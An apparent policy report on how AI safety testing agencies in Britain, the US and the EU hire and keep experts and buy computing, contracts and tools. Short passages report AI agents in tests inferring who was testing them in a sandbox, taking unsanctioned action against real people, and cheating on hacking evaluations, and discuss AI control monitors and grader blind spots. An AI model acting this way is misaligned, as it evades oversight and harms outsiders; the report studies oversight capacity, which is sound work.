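The Tech Force is good evidence that a government can hire technical staff quickly, but weaker evidence that it can hire AI experts. Most recruits will work on projects such as modernizing federal databases, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that testing AI models is not on the program's list of projects. A government can hire hundreds of capable software engineers and still lack people who can tell whether a frontier model has cheated on an evaluation.

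The program has also tried to borrow managers from its partner companies. They take unpaid leave and can keep their unvested shares, an arrangement the Justice Department has approved. The program had more than 15 candidates in May. A manager on leave from Google could fairly easily improve the housing department's software, but the US center would find it much harder to use the same person to judge whether Google's newest model was safe.

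### Grades and passports in Brussels

The European Commission has less room for exceptions than Britain or the United States. Its permanent officials normally have to pass a competition, while temporary and contract agents join for a limited period. Contract agents are placed in one of four function groups, and their grade within the group depends largely on qualifications and years of experience. A researcher who finished a doctorate last year therefore starts at a low grade, even if several companies are competing to hire them.

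Transformer found AI Office salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in job postings from 2025. EU staff pay EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and usually keep more than a Belgian employee on the same gross salary. If someone paid 20% tax on $120,000, a worker taxed at 45% would need to earn about $175,000 to take home the same $96,000. Even with this advantage, the office's salaries don't come close to what AI companies pay.

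Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that the rigid pay scales leave little room to attract people from companies.

The AI Office can only employ EU citizens. It is also under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities on its staff, which Baneth thinks is an unwritten political wish, not a legal requirement. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that few Europeans have the right skills, and that many who have them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. If a candidate declines, the office has to find another qualified European, ideally from a country underrepresented on its staff.

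Slow hiring shrinks an already small pool of candidates. If, for illustration, 20% of the remaining good candidates accepted another job each month, an employer that took a week to hire could still get 95% of them, one that took 100 days could get 48%, and one that took seven months could get 21%. The slowest employer would need between four and five times as many suitable applicants as the fastest to make the same number of hires. The losses are probably worst among the strongest candidates, who get the most offers.

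The AI Office has now filled the two leadership vacancies that drew the most criticism, but it took a long time. In December 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, would head the safety unit. The post had been empty since June 2024.

The Commission still had no lead scientific adviser at that point, a year after applications had closed. The adviser is supposed to focus on testing and evaluating general-purpose models, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission had first looked for someone on its own staff, judging by the headline of MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* objected that the EU institutions were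 very unlikely to employ a suitable scientist already, and called talent the "number one bottleneck".

The office eventually appointed Alessandro Abate, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Abate is an Oxford professor who works on verification, which means using mathematics to check that a system behaves as intended. He is the kind of outside scientist the think tank wanted. His appointment also shows that the citizenship rule doesn't restrict where candidates work, so the office can recruit Europeans from British universities and American companies.

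The office has also made good hires below the top. In two recruitment rounds in 2024, the Commission found 27 technology specialists for the office, and the office's safety unit attracted people from Oxford and Google. In June 2026 the Commission also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can review difficult questions or warn about new dangers, but the office's own staff still have to deal with companies day to day.

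The Commission is reviewing its own administration, which may lead to broader reform. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reported that this is its first such review in more than 25 years, with final recommendations due by the end of 2026. Outside advisers to the review criticized a culture that punishes failed experiments more than inaction, which could help explain why few managers try unusual ways of hiring. But even a bold reform would come too late for the AI Office's first months of enforcement.

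### What AI companies pay

Anthropic's latest prospectus, which the company has to update before it sells shares to the public, gives an unusually direct measure of the competition. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reported that the company's average compensation cost in the third quarter of 2026 was $106,920 per employee per month. Over a year, that would be

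$106,920 × 12 = $1,283,040.

OpenAI pays in the same range. Its stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*.

These averages overstate what a typical recruit would give up, because they include shares, which can lose value, and a few very large packages raise them. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for a software engineer at a leading AI company lower, at just over $500,000, based on employees' own reports. The table compares both figures with the highest government salaries, converting pounds at the 2025 rate of $1.35.

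| Government salary | In dollars | $500,000 median as a multiple | Anthropic average as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, highest level | about $196,000 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| US General Schedule ceiling (2025) | $195,200 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| EU AI Office, top of advertised range (2025) | $120,000 | 4.2 | 10.7 |

The British institute has far more staff than the US center, although their maximum salaries are almost identical. This is partly because the institute has a larger budget, which pays for more posts. The same salary is also more competitive in London, where technology companies generally pay less than in San Francisco. And the institute can offer an engineer a high salary without first finding them a place in the top grade of a general pay scale.

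A government could afford to match the median company salary. If the US center paid 100 technical staff $500,000 each instead of $195,200, it would need another $30.5 million a year, which is twice the center's 2026 funding but very little for the federal government. The harder problem is political. Each of these staff would earn more than the president, who earns $400,000, and other scientists at NIST would ask why they deserved so much less.

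### Why some experts accept less

The British institute has about 100 technical staff who work for far less than a frontier company would pay. Its early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The institute offers its staff plenty of computing power, influence on government policy, freedom from commercial pressure and early access to several companies' models. A researcher at OpenAI, by contrast, can normally study OpenAI's unreleased models but not Anthropic's.

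Even very high pay doesn't guarantee that people will stay. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. This is only one person, and someone with that much money can more easily put other things ahead of pay. Still, the case fits the idea that leading researchers choose jobs partly for the work.

The British evidence has a selection problem because headcounts include only people who accepted offers. The share of candidates who declined, and their reasons, would be much more informative. Some of the institute's recruits came from universities, and its pay looks generous compared with academic salaries. Mission and access clearly attract some experts, but the evidence doesn't show that they would attract enough for an agency several times the institute's size.

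In October 2026 the AI Security Institute listed eight openings, four of which only invited expressions of interest. This short list doesn't show whether the institute can hire the experts it needs. It could mean that hiring is going well, or that the institute has no money for more posts.

The AI Office struggled to recruit, even though its legal powers are much stronger than the British institute's and might be expected to attract researchers who care about AI safety. Strong legal powers therefore don't seem to be enough to draw experts into government when pay is low and hiring is slow.

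Political backing probably matters more than pay. Collin Burns was removed after four days as director of the US center, and Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported in November that the center had no leader. A researcher thinking of giving up company shares for a government job has good reason to worry about whether the job will last. Better pay might persuade some people to take the risk, but a stable center could hire the same people for less.

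Access to models also affects hiring. If the September 2026 dispute over pre-release testing had lasted a year instead of a few weeks, the institute would have lost one of the best reasons it can give candidates to accept its salaries.

### What other governments could copy

Class approvals are the easiest part of the British approach to copy, because a recruitment regulator can stop approving cases one by one and still set conditions and check the results. The US government already has similar flexibility in its direct-hire and excepted-service rules, so its agencies could gain more by speeding up clearances and onboarding. In May 2026, about 190 Tech Force recruits had been hired but had not yet started.

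The technical allowance would be harder to transfer. OPM could approve critical position pay for a few American posts, but a general allowance for the center's technical staff would probably need an act of Congress. The EU's staff rules cover all its institutions, and the Parliament and the member states must agree to any change. Officials in other departments would have a strong interest in the outcome.

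The EU's biggest obstacle to hiring experts is its citizenship requirement. Even if it paid British salaries and hired within a month, the AI Office could not employ an American or Indian researcher who had no EU citizenship. It could commission work from outside experts, but only under procurement rules. The US center is better placed because many of the people it needs already live near its San Francisco office, although US citizenship rules also exclude many foreign researchers.

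Copying Britain's AI Security Institute would become less effective as more governments did it. The institute built a team of about 100 when few other public bodies were competing seriously for the same people. Anthropic alone has roughly 5,300 employees, judging by its quarterly pay bill, so the industry has enough technical people to staff several small agencies. But only some of them know how to test frontier models and would consider a government job. One public body's hire can also be another's loss, as when Friederike Grosse-Holz, an experienced specialist, moved from the British institute to the EU's safety unit.

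## Can they keep the experts they hire?

There is little public data on how often experts leave these agencies. The British institute doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate, and the evidence for the US center and the EU AI Office consists of individual departures. Headcounts show only the net change. The British institute's technical staff grew from about 90 to about 100 between August 2025 and early 2026, which could mean that 10 people joined and nobody left, or that 40 joined and 30 left.

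### Two-year terms in Britain

The institute's contracts give a better idea of how long people stay. When it uses a class approval to hire someone on a director's salary or above, its parent department must report the appointment to the Civil Service Commission, the recruitment regulator. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* names 15 people at the institute whom the department reported between April and October 2025. All 15 have 24-month appointments. They include the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer, but also software and research engineers, who are probably listed because of their pay rather than their rank.

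The list leaves out anyone hired through open competition, and technical staff in lower grades, some of whom DSIT also appointed by exception in 2024. The figure of 15 covers only about half a year, and the Commission has since published a further list for October 2025 to March 2026.

If each term began around the date the department reported it, the first will end in April 2027 and the last in October 2027. The department reported six of the 15 on one day in October and four on one day in July, so several may end close together.

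A temporary appointment doesn't automatically become permanent. Someone whose term is ending can compete for a permanent post, hope for an extension, or leave. The Civil Service Commission grants some extensions. Its *October 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) records a nine-month extension for an inclusion adviser at the education department, and its *December 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) records a two-month extension for a government lawyer. Both were on secondment and neither worked at the institute, so these cases show only that extensions are possible.

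The Civil Service Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period", which suggests it might not renew the same people indefinitely. An engineer who has to win an open competition to keep a job may well accept a company's offer before learning the result. There seems to be no public count of how many of the institute's earlier recruits stayed beyond two years.

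Fixed terms do have advantages. The institute can let a weak recruit go without a dismissal procedure. It also knows the date of most departures two years ahead, so it could advertise a post six months before the term ends and have a successor ready.

### Length of stay and speed of hiring

How much a two-year term costs an agency depends on how quickly it can find a replacement. Let *L* be the average time someone stays in a post and *V* the average time the post then stands empty. Over the long run, the share of posts with someone in them is

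*L* / (*L* + *V*).

If people stay an average of 24 months and replacing them takes six, each post is filled 24/30 of the time, or 80%. If replacing them takes one month, that rises to 24/25, or 96%. An agency with 100 posts would then have an average of 16 more people at work, without budgeting for new posts. If replacing people still took six months, they would have to stay an average of 144 months, or 12 years, for the agency to reach 96%.

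This measure, which makes faster hiring look much better than longer stays, leaves out the time new staff need to learn the agency's tools and methods. If that takes three months, during which they produce nothing useful, the productive share of posts is (*L* − 3)/(*L* + *V*).

| Average stay | Time to replace someone | Posts filled | Posts filled by someone past the first three months | Hires needed each year per 100 posts |
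|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 months | 80% | 70% | 40 |
| 2 years | 1 month | 96% | 84% | 48 |
| 4 years | 6 months | 89% | 83% | 22 |
| 4 years | 1 month | 98% | 92% | 24 |

For the slow agency in the first row, doubling the length of stay helps almost as much as cutting each vacancy to a month, and it nearly halves the number of people the agency has to hire. Faster replacement alone raises that number, because each post comes open more often. Technical staff have to design the skills tests and judge the results, so 48 hires a year would take a good deal of their time away from testing models.

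The two problems also make each other worse. If 20 of 100 posts are empty and the workload stays the same, each of the remaining 80 people has 25% more work, and some of them will leave sooner. The same personnel office then has more vacancies to fill, which can slow hiring.

Long vacancies are especially harmful in senior jobs. The EU AI Office's head of safety post was vacant for about 18 months. If every vacancy lasted that long, each person hired would have to stay six years for the post to be filled 80% of the time.

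### Strain at the British institute

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several people at the British institute had taken mental health leave or received professional counseling. According to *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이원지, 2026), an account of that report in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, four people familiar with the matter described the pressure of intensive testing before each new model came out and mentioned how fast the technology was improving and spreading.

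The report gives no rate, only "several", and any employer with 200 to 250 staff will have some people on sick leave. Still, the report points to a loss of capacity that headcounts don't show, because they include people on leave.

More testers would probably ease the deadlines but do little for a researcher distressed by what the tests reveal. The institute also has limited control over its schedule, since companies decide when to release a model and how long before that to share it. A legal right to a minimum testing period might reduce the strain as much as ten more recruits would, which is one argument for putting legal powers first.

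### Changes at the top

The AI Security Institute's leadership changed considerably in 2026. In mid-year the institute listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. By late September, Beaumont had returned to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and Henry de Zoete had become director, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. Leung became vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

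Irving announced his departure in *Reflections on AISI*, a post on his website, naml.us. He had started in April 2024 and stayed for a little over two years. He said he was returning to the San Francisco area for family reasons, planned to start a nonprofit research group there, and would remain an adviser to the institute. He called it his favorite job so far. He was also trying to recruit his successor, which gave him a reason to describe the job favorably, but nothing in his account suggests that low pay or bureaucracy drove him out. He thought government friction had in many ways fallen, because good results had earned the institute more freedom.

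His account also gives some idea of what is lost when an expert leaves after two years. At first, he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, he spread about 80% of it across most of the institute's research teams. A successor may know as much about machine learning but would need time to learn what each team is doing and which officials to talk to. His advisory role should reduce the loss.

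None of these three leadership moves was to an AI company. Much depends on whether staff at the next level down stay, including the 15 people whose terms end in 2027.

### Departures in Washington and Brussels

Politics explains most of the known turnover at the head of the US center. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Collin Burns and Chris Fall then both took over and left within a four-month period in 2026. The staff below them kept working, and in May 2026 the center reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

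The US administration's 2025 cuts shrank the federal workforce by about 250,000 through firings and resignations. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* found that about a quarter of the AI-specific job listings it studied dated from 2024 or later. Many of the people hired were therefore still on probation when the cuts began in February 2025, and managers could dismiss them much more easily than established staff.

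The US center was little more than a year old at that point, so many of its own employees were probably in the same position. There is no public count of how many it lost. Its parent agency, NIST, had no general exemption from the cuts. Probation normally lasts one year in the competitive service, but many people in the excepted service need two years to gain full appeal rights. An agency that uses the excepted service to hire quickly may therefore have staff who are easier to remove in the next round of cuts.

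Transformer found from public LinkedIn posts that at least two members of the EU AI Office in Brussels moved to the British institute in 2025. That is under 2% of a staff of more than 125, but the true share could be higher because people don't always announce a new job online. A move between agencies is a much smaller loss for oversight as a whole than a move to a company. It still hurts the AI Office, which has fewer evaluators than the British institute.

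### Where federal AI chiefs go

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (October 2026) is the closest thing to a systematic study of former government AI officials, though it covers a different kind of job. It looked at 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the post mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them.

Travis Hoppe, for example, worked in federal science and data jobs for 15 years, became the first chief AI officer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and now has the same title at a private firm, according to GovCIO's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*.

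The finding slightly eases the fear that officials take government AI jobs mainly to get into the industry, but it doesn't transfer easily to model testers. Chief AI officers manage their agencies' own use of AI and usually have long careers behind them. A 28-year-old who spends two years testing unreleased models could have very different job prospects afterwards.

A study of former officers also can't measure how often officers leave, because it leaves out everyone who stayed. FedScoop found that several chief AI officers had kept their posts through the change of administration, including those at the agriculture, commerce and veterans departments. With only 27 people in the study, each person accounts for almost four percentage points in any result.

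### Leaving for an AI company

British records show that a few officials have moved directly to AI companies. Senior civil servants who want to take an outside job must apply to their department, which can impose a waiting period or other conditions. DSIT publishes its decisions for the two lower levels of the senior civil service and equivalent staff. Its record for 2025 includes two officials who joined Anthropic.

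One was the department's head of AI engineering, who left the civil service on December 1, 2025 and started at Anthropic the next day. The published conditions barred this official from using privileged government information but did not ban lobbying. The other was a deputy director for international AI policy, who joined Anthropic 18 days after leaving. This official had to withdraw from live policy discussions at once, avoid contact with the government for three months, and refrain for a year from lobbying for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular, but could still work on the company's existing agreement with the government.

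The AI Security Institute doesn't appear in either job title, or in any other title in the record up to March 2026. The record covers only senior staff, so some of the institute's testers could have moved to companies without leaving a public trace. For the first quarter of 2026, DSIT (2026) lists four departures, none to an AI developer. All four accepted lobbying bans of one or two years.

American and European rules also focus on influence. US criminal law permanently bars former federal employees from representing a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which they were substantially involved. Senior officials also cannot try to influence their old agency for a year after leaving. Former EU staff must report any job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions if it relates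 to their recent work and conflicts with the institution's interests. Former senior EU officials normally cannot lobby their old colleagues for a year.

A lobbying ban makes sense for a policy official but does much less to restrict a tester, who may never need to speak to a minister. Testers know which questions an agency asks and which weaknesses its methods miss, and a company could use that knowledge to prepare a model for the test. Testers at the British institute have also seen several companies' unreleased models. A rule against using privileged information formally prohibits using any of this knowledge, but the agency would struggle to prove that a former tester had broken it. Companies that share models voluntarily could respond to that risk by sharing less.

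Staff also face a conflict of interest before they leave, because a tester who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to write a damaging report about it. Economists have studied this in the careers of bank and securities regulators, but AI agencies are too young and small for similar research.

Even a job move that breaks no rule can reduce trust in an agency. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials may have contributed to the company's bad relations with Trump's technology advisers. In Britain, the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, resigned in September 2026 after joining Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that members of parliament wanted to know how the conflict of interest had been cleared. The same arrangement would have been far harder to defend at an agency that oversees AI companies, which ARIA does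 not.

The argument for letting experts move between government and AI companies is that knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly. When the British institute began its research on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried to evade its developers, no company had such defenses in place, according to Irving. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors for this purpose. An expert who left a company in 2023 and never went back would have no inside experience of that work.

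People from companies also bring their employers' assumptions. Irving admitted that when he left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. After two years at the institute, he concluded that he had been wrong and that independent groups could try strategies that companies neglect. If he had gone back to a company, he would have taken that view with him. Staff who move between companies and the agency can therefore improve practice at both, provided the agency keeps enough experienced people to train newcomers.

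How much movement from government to AI companies is acceptable depends on what the official decides. A British tester who finds a flaw and reports it to the company has little power to trade for a job. An EU official who helps decide on a fine of hundreds of millions of euros has a great deal, so it is easier to justify a strict waiting period before that official can join a company.

Waiting periods also make recruitment harder. If an agency barred its testers from working for frontier companies for a year after a two-year term, and paid their salaries during that year, its salary costs per term would rise by 50%. A paid wait of three months would add 12.5%. An unpaid year would cost the agency nothing directly, but many of its preferred candidates would refuse the job. It would be much cheaper to take testers off a company's models as soon as they begin talking to it about a job, though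 this only works if someone else at the agency can finish the test. DSIT already requires something similar of some policy officials.

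## Can they buy computing power, tools and outside help in time?

An agency that can't hire or keep a biologist can pay a contractor for the same work, and it can rent computers instead of building a laboratory. Buying also gets around pay scales and citizenship rules. But public purchasing procedures are slow, and a contract signed after a model has been replaced does little to help test that model.

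### What a testing body has to buy

Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds. A closed model usually runs on its developer's machines, and testers send it tasks remotely. Testers need many AI chips of their own mainly for open-weight models, which they have to run themselves, and for research that retrains a model or looks inside it.

The need for computing power is growing. Evaluations usually cap the computing an AI agent may use on a task, and UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears. An agency that limits computing to save money may therefore underestimate a model's capabilities. If the US center divided its $15 million for 2026 in the proportions of IFP's cost model, it would spend about $1.0 million on computing and $1.3 million on outside contracts and grants.

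The British institute has avoided much of this problem because it can use computers that the government bought for researchers in general. It has priority access to the AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government announced £225 million for the machine in November 2023 and opened it fully in July 2025. A testing body that built its own supercomputer from scratch would have waited while developers released several generations of models. There seems to be no public figure for how much of the machine's time the institute uses, so the £1.5 billion value of the wider program is a poor guide to the institute's own supply.

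Secure facilities are harder to buy ready-made, because a commercial cloud contract can supply the computers but the agency's own engineers still have to design the isolation. In April 2026, UK AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated. The agent worked out which organization was testing it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Later that year, agents in a routine hacking test took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute published an update on its security changes on October 1 and said that work remained.

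Testers also need specialists and suitable access terms. For example, a biologist has to judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a pathogen. The terms of an ordinary customer account may forbid the attacks used to test safeguards, and the agency also needs permission to keep records and share results. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had a similar problem with a different kind of AI, a mapping model. It could not share some of the model's outputs with partners because it had not obtained the data rights when it signed the contract, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

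### From a stated need to a signed contract

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes the usual steps in a US government purchase. Officials define what they need, plan the purchase and write a solicitation. They then evaluate the offers, negotiate and choose a supplier. After the award, they have to check that the supplier does the work.

The British sequence is similar, and each stage has a public notice. A department that consults possible suppliers first normally has to announce that too, according to *Module 2*, a government guide to these notices. It then publishes a tender notice and waits for bids. The minimum wait is between 10 and 35 days, depending on the circumstances, according to Procurement Portal's *Timescale tracker*. After the department announces the winner, a standstill of eight working days gives losing bidders time to object before the department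 signs the contract.

The durations below don't all measure the same thing, but they give an idea of the scale.

| Purchase | Duration | Period measured |
|---|---|---|
| US defense contracts and orders above $250,000 (2022) | 32 days (median) | solicitation to award |
| High-value competitive US defense purchases (2019–2022) | 322 days | solicitation to award |
| National, regional and local authorities in the EU (2021) | 96 days | award procedure |
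| UK public tenders, a vendor's estimate | 30 to more than 90 days | tender to award |

The first figure comes from Federal News Network's account of a GAO audit, and the second from the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards*. The Pentagon has far more contracting staff than NIST, and its median includes simple orders under existing contracts, so a new kind of AI test would probably take longer than 32 days to buy. The EU figure was only 62.5 days in 2011, according to EIPA's *The Future of Public Procurement*, and it doesn't cover the Commission's own purchases. No official average for Britain is easy to find, so the estimate comes from Tracker Intelligence's *How Long Does It Take to Award a Tender?*.

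GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) defines lead time as the period from soliciting offers to awarding the contract, so the American figures also leave out the months an agency may spend deciding what to ask for. An agency short of experts is likely to be slow at that stage, because whoever writes the requirements for a hacking test has to know what a good one looks like. The four large agencies whose purchases GAO examined in its 2026 review were not yet systematically recording what they learned from buying AI, so an agency new to buying it can't easily copy their contracts.

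New models come out faster than agencies can complete most of these purchases. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 in June. In July, the British and American testers assessed Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Mythos 5.1 and Astra followed around the start of September, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were out by September 24. This incomplete list has nine notable models in less than six months, or about one every three weeks, which is too fast for any agency to run a separate tender for each.

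### The EU AI Office's €9 million tender

The EU AI Office bought help for several years in a single tender. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divided the work into six lots. Five cover types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and broader effects on society. The sixth covers software and cloud support for testing agents. The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

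The contractors on the five risk lots will run workshops to identify how harm could occur, build evaluations that only the Commission can see, and adapt public ones. Keeping evaluations private prevents companies from training their models on the questions. The contractors also have to provide complex tests on demand, such as attacks on a model's safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task.

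The tender was open by July 17, 2025, and bids were due on August 25, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). On February 2, 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI announced that it would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). That was 200 days after the July report and 161 days after the bid deadline. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to Astra in less time. The contract may have been signed somewhat before the announcement, but preparing the tender before July also took time.

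Still, the contractors started six months before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The CBRN contract runs for three years, so the Commission can request new tests without another tender. A 200-day wait every three years is much less harmful than one for every model.

The small budget is a bigger weakness. The CBRN lot was worth €1.8 million, according to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post encouraging safety groups to bid. That is €600,000 a year for three years, to cover four kinds of weapon and six organizations. If a specialist costs €200,000 a year, the money pays for the equivalent of three specialists, who could develop good tests but could not examine every new model in depth.

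The contract also relies on the same few experts that other governments use. SecureBio (2026), which will write the biological tests, already had a contract for similar work with the US center. It can reuse an existing virology test, but if both governments want an urgent assessment of the same model in the same week, one of them may have to wait.

### The US center's loan

The US center's $10 million loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created to help agencies replace old computer systems. The GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced the loan in July 2024, eight months after the Biden administration announced the center. The center was to use the money to build evaluation tools, test models and safeguards, and write guidance for other agencies.

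GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that, since February 2024, new borrowers have had to repay at least half the money unless two other agencies agree to an exception. Repayment starts within a year of the first transfer and normally ends within five years. The center's own agreement may differ, but on the minimum terms it would owe $5 million, or an average of $1 million a year, which is a tenth of its regular appropriation.

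A department that replaces an old mainframe may save enough on maintenance to repay the Technology Modernization Fund, but the AI Safety Institute, a testing center, has no comparable savings. The fund's managers expected the institute's work to save the government billions of dollars, but other agencies would keep most of that. In FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, welcomed the money but said the institute needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations".

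The fund is also an unreliable source of more money. Its authority lapsed in December 2025, which froze nearly $200 million in available funds, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Congressional Spending Deal Could Revive Technology Modernization Fund*. Congress revived it until the end of September 2026, and the stopgap spending law signed on September 2 extended it only to December 11 (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). Borrowed money doesn't make purchasing much faster either. In the projects GAO examined, agencies still used competitive procedures for 154 of 177 contract actions.

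### Faster routes

A framework contract is the simplest way to speed up a purchase. The government approves several suppliers and agrees on prices in advance, and an agency places an order when it needs something. The American Federal Supply Schedule works this way for everything from office furniture to software. Framework contracts suit cloud computing, which large suppliers sell in standard units. They are less suitable for hiring a small biology group that has never sold to the government and may not be an approved supplier.

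An agency can also award a contract without competition. American rules allow this when, for example, only one supplier can do the work or the need is very urgent. Britain's science department used a direct award to hire an organization to recruit experts for the International AI Safety Report, a research review that many governments support. The department published its intention to make the award on April 23, 2025 and the award itself 26 days later, on May 19 (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *International Resource*, 2025). The contract went to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, for £720,000 (Stotles, *International Resource*).

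Open Contracting Partnership's *The UK Procurement Act one year on* (2026) found that direct awards made up about 35% of the value of British contracts, excluding government-wide frameworks. An agency that makes a direct award gives up the chance to compare bids and has to explain why it chose that supplier. A safety agency should be especially careful because many of its staff know the potential contractors personally.

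Some US agencies have the required authorization from Congress to sign "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard purchasing regulations. These agreements suit work whose result nobody can specify in advance, such as a new method for finding backdoors. But the agency needs good lawyers and technical staff to negotiate many of the protections that a normal contract would include, such as rights to data and software.

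Grants let an agency fund research without specifying every product. In February 2026, the British institute's Alignment Project had £27 million, including money from partners, and announced its first 60 projects. In the United States, NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for an AI research center. According to its announcement, NIST also expanded an existing collaboration to put $20 million into two centers run by MITRE, a nonprofit that operates research centers for the government. The $20 million is more than the testing center's entire 2026 funding, although MITRE's centers work on AI for manufacturing and for protecting infrastructure. NIST can evidently spend large sums when it has a suitable arrangement in place. But it gives up control over the work, because a university with a three-year research plan won't drop it to test a model coming out next week.

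The cheapest route is an agreement with the developer that involves no payment. The US center signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agency doesn't have to run a tender, and it gets something it couldn't buy elsewhere. But it can't enforce a delivery date, as the British institute found when it lost early access in September 2026. An agreement with one agency also may not help another. CISA was still waiting for Mythos weeks after its release.

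### Building the tools in-house

The British institute wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and released it for free in April 2024, about five months after the institute's launch. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them, and a way of scoring the results. The procedure can give the model tools and let it work through many steps. Once an evaluator has written a test, they can usually run it on another model with only a small change, so each new model takes less work to test.

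The institute has since added software for isolating agents, reading their transcripts and running AI control experiments. In June 2026 it also released parts of the engineering systems behind its evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators abroad, including in the United States, use Inspect. A small agency can therefore start with tools that would have taken it a year or more to buy or write.

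The institute needed good engineers to build Inspect and needs some of them to maintain it. Building in-house therefore leaves one agency with the hiring problem, but that agency can then help the others. If many testers depend on the same software, a mistake in it could affect all their results. Open code reduces that danger because outsiders can find and correct errors. An agency can still keep its most sensitive questions private while using public software to run them.

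### How much of the work AI can do

Agencies already use AI to test AI. Models can score thousands of answers in the time a person takes to read a few, and UK AISI has published a statistical method for checking whether these automated graders are reliable. Its Scout and Transect tools help people analyze the long records that agents produce. In July 2026, its engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of their research platform. The European Commission has sought a contractor for a chatbot to answer small companies' questions about the AI Act, according to its *Tender Specifications*. The chatbot could save officials some time, but it has little to do with frontier models.

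Software can also avoid unnecessary tests. The British institute's optstop tool continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. A standard formula shows why this helps. To estimate a success rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

independent attempts. For a margin of five percentage points, a model that succeeds half the time needs about 384 attempts, while one that succeeds 5% of the time needs about 73. Running 384 attempts on every task would waste most of the computing spent on the second kind.

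Reading transcripts is harder to automate safely. The institute found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Suppose 10,000 transcripts include 100 with cheating, and an AI reader catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. People would then read 585 transcripts instead of 10,000, of which 495 would be honest, and they would miss 10 that contain cheating.

The AI reader would also miss 10 cases among the 9,415 transcripts it didn't flag. If people checked a random 500 of those transcripts, they would have only about a 42% chance of finding even one missed case, so they could easily conclude that the AI had missed nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agency still needs people to check transcripts the AI didn't flag, and to plant known examples of cheating to see whether the AI catches them.

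An AI reader may share the blind spots of the model it is grading, especially if the same company made both. Using a competitor's model reduces this risk, but the agency then depends on one company it oversees to judge another. An open-weight model run on the agency's own computers would be more independent but probably less capable.

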